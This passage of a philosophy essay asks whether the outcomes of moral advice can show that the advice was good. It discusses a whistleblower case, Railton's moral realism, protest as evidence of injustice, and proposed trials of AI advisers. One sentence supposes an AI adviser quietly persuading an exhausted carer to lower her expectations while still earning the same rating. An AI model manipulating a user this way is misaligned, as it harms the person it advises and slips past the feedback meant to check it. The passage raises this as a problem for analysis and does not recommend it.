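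The first four rows are valuable because outcomes can expose bad moral advice whenever the advice depends on a false prediction. If an adviser says in a hundred such cases that the whistleblower will keep their job, and 40 lose it, people should stop relying on the adviser's forecasts.

People can disagree about the fifth row even after adding up the money. After eight years of lower pay, Dana will have lost £24,000, as much as the customers got back. Someone who counts every pound equally might say the loss and the gain cancel out, before counting the fraud she prevented. Others would say the customers had a right to their money and Dana had no right to a quiet life at their expense. They also have to decide whether the dishonest colleague's lost salary counts at all.

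Riaz could say this is still elementary, and most people would probably agree that Dana did the right thing. But if Dana had two children to support and would have been out of work for two years, and each customer had lost £5, people could know every outcome and still disagree, as the program and the ethicists did about the woman's promise.

The elementary cases raise a different doubt about Riaz's fourth step. Two advisers might both think, as nearly everyone does, that cheating pensioners is wrong and that whistleblowers shouldn't suffer. But one is much better at predicting how managers react, and tells clients to go to the auditors first and keep copies of the invoices. That adviser's clients will do better because the adviser knows more about firms, not more about morality. Riaz argues that practical advice has to rest on at least some knowledge of what people ought to do. That seems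 right, but the adviser may need no more moral knowledge than the client already has.

### Discontent as evidence of injustice

Riaz's proposal draws on earlier work by Peter Railton, who applied a similar idea to whole societies. *Moral Realism* (Railton 1986) starts with Lonnie, a traveller with an upset stomach who craves milk. He is dehydrated, and milk makes him worse. Later he happens to drink 7-Up and feels better, and after a few more trips he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill, without ever learning why they work. What is good for Lonnie is a fact about his body and circumstances, and his desires changed to fit that fact because he felt its effects.

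Railton defines what is good for a person as, roughly, what they would want for themselves in their actual situation if they had full information and reasoned well. An arrangement is morally right to the extent that it would be rational to approve of it with full information, counting the interests of everyone affected equally. Societies can then learn in somewhat the way Lonnie does:

1. An institution gives too little weight to the interests of some group.
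2. Members of the group are frustrated, even if they believe that the institution is just. They may work less willingly or stop respecting the authorities.
3. When they get the chance to organise, they and their allies put pressure on everyone else.
4. The rules change to give their interests more weight.

Railton's examples include rebellions against feudal estates and campaigns for the vote and for collective bargaining. Such protests give the neglected group a way to report back, which the elderly customers lacked until Dana spoke up. Railton's account also offers an answer to Harman, since injustice would help explain why people rebel.

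But the explanation depends on Railton's definition, which he acknowledges presupposes a particular moral theory. Someone who believes that God appointed the nobles to rule could agree that the peasants are miserable and that misery causes revolts, but deny that the peasants' interests should count equally. A revolt is good evidence that people's interests are going unmet, but it is evidence of injustice only for those who accept a definition like Railton's.

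Protest is also an unreliable measure of how badly a group is treated. Railton notes that long-suffering groups often rise up only when someone threatens a customary entitlement, so a revolt may come long after the injustice began. Powerful groups can also protest when they lose an unfair privilege. Some groups are too scattered or frightened to organise, and plantation slavery lasted for hundreds of years. Children and future generations can't organise at all, and Railton says that pressure on their behalf depends on other people making the children's interests part of their own.

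People can also adapt to bad conditions. If a girl grows up being told that school is for her brothers, she may never want to go, and she may say in a survey that she is content. Railton allows for this, because what she wants may differ from what she would want if she knew more. Researchers could offer school places to some girls at random and ask them a few years later whether they would give school up. If hardly any would, that would be good evidence that their earlier contentment came from a lack of experience, though not conclusive evidence, because school has shaped their preferences too.

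An AI adviser creates a version of this problem. If an exhausted woman who cares for her father asks for help, the adviser could find her some respite or gradually persuade her to expect less from life. She might give either kind of advice the same rating.

### Effects nobody sees, and duties without effects

Some results come too late to serve as feedback. If a machine advises a government to spend less on hospitals now to prevent floods in 2150, everyone involved in the decision will be dead before anyone can check the forecast. Medical researchers also wait for outcomes, but usually only for years.

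Other results are too rare to provide much feedback. Most people who drive home drunk on an adviser's suggestion will arrive safely. Even if researchers follow 1,000 such cases and find no accidents, the true accident rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. An AI system has an advantage over a human adviser because it can give similar advice to millions of people, though someone would still have to collect the results.

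Some duties may hold whatever the results. Suppose a man promises a dying friend that he will visit her grave every year. She has no family, and nobody else knows about the promise. If he stops going, no one will ever be measurably worse off. A utilitarian may conclude that he is free to stop, while a Kantian may conclude that he has wronged her. Riaz's assessors would have nothing to observe. They could insist that a duty with no effect on anyone's life isn't a real duty, but they would then be taking the utilitarian's side.

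### Where the check works best

Railton expects feedback to work best where nearly everyone has similar interests, most people can harm one another, and the benefits of cooperation are easy to see. The clearest examples are rules against violence, theft and breaking promises. Feedback works worst where some people have far more power than others, as with slavery and caste, or where the question is how much people owe strangers.

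The results of personal advice also seem most informative when they come soon, everyone affected can report them, and the parties already agree on what would count as an improvement. Many ordinary moral problems meet these conditions, such as how to apologise, how to tell a friend an unwelcome truth, or how to share housework.

Brothers and sisters who are arguing over who should look after their mother could agree, before getting any advice, on what a fair arrangement would have to achieve. Researchers could then randomly assign such families to advice from a machine or an experienced mediator, and a year later ask everyone involved whether the arrangement had achieved it. They would have to include the mother, since her children might all be satisfied with an arrangement that left her lonely. If 60 percent of families succeeded with the mediator and 70 percent with the machine, a trial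 would need about 350 families in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.
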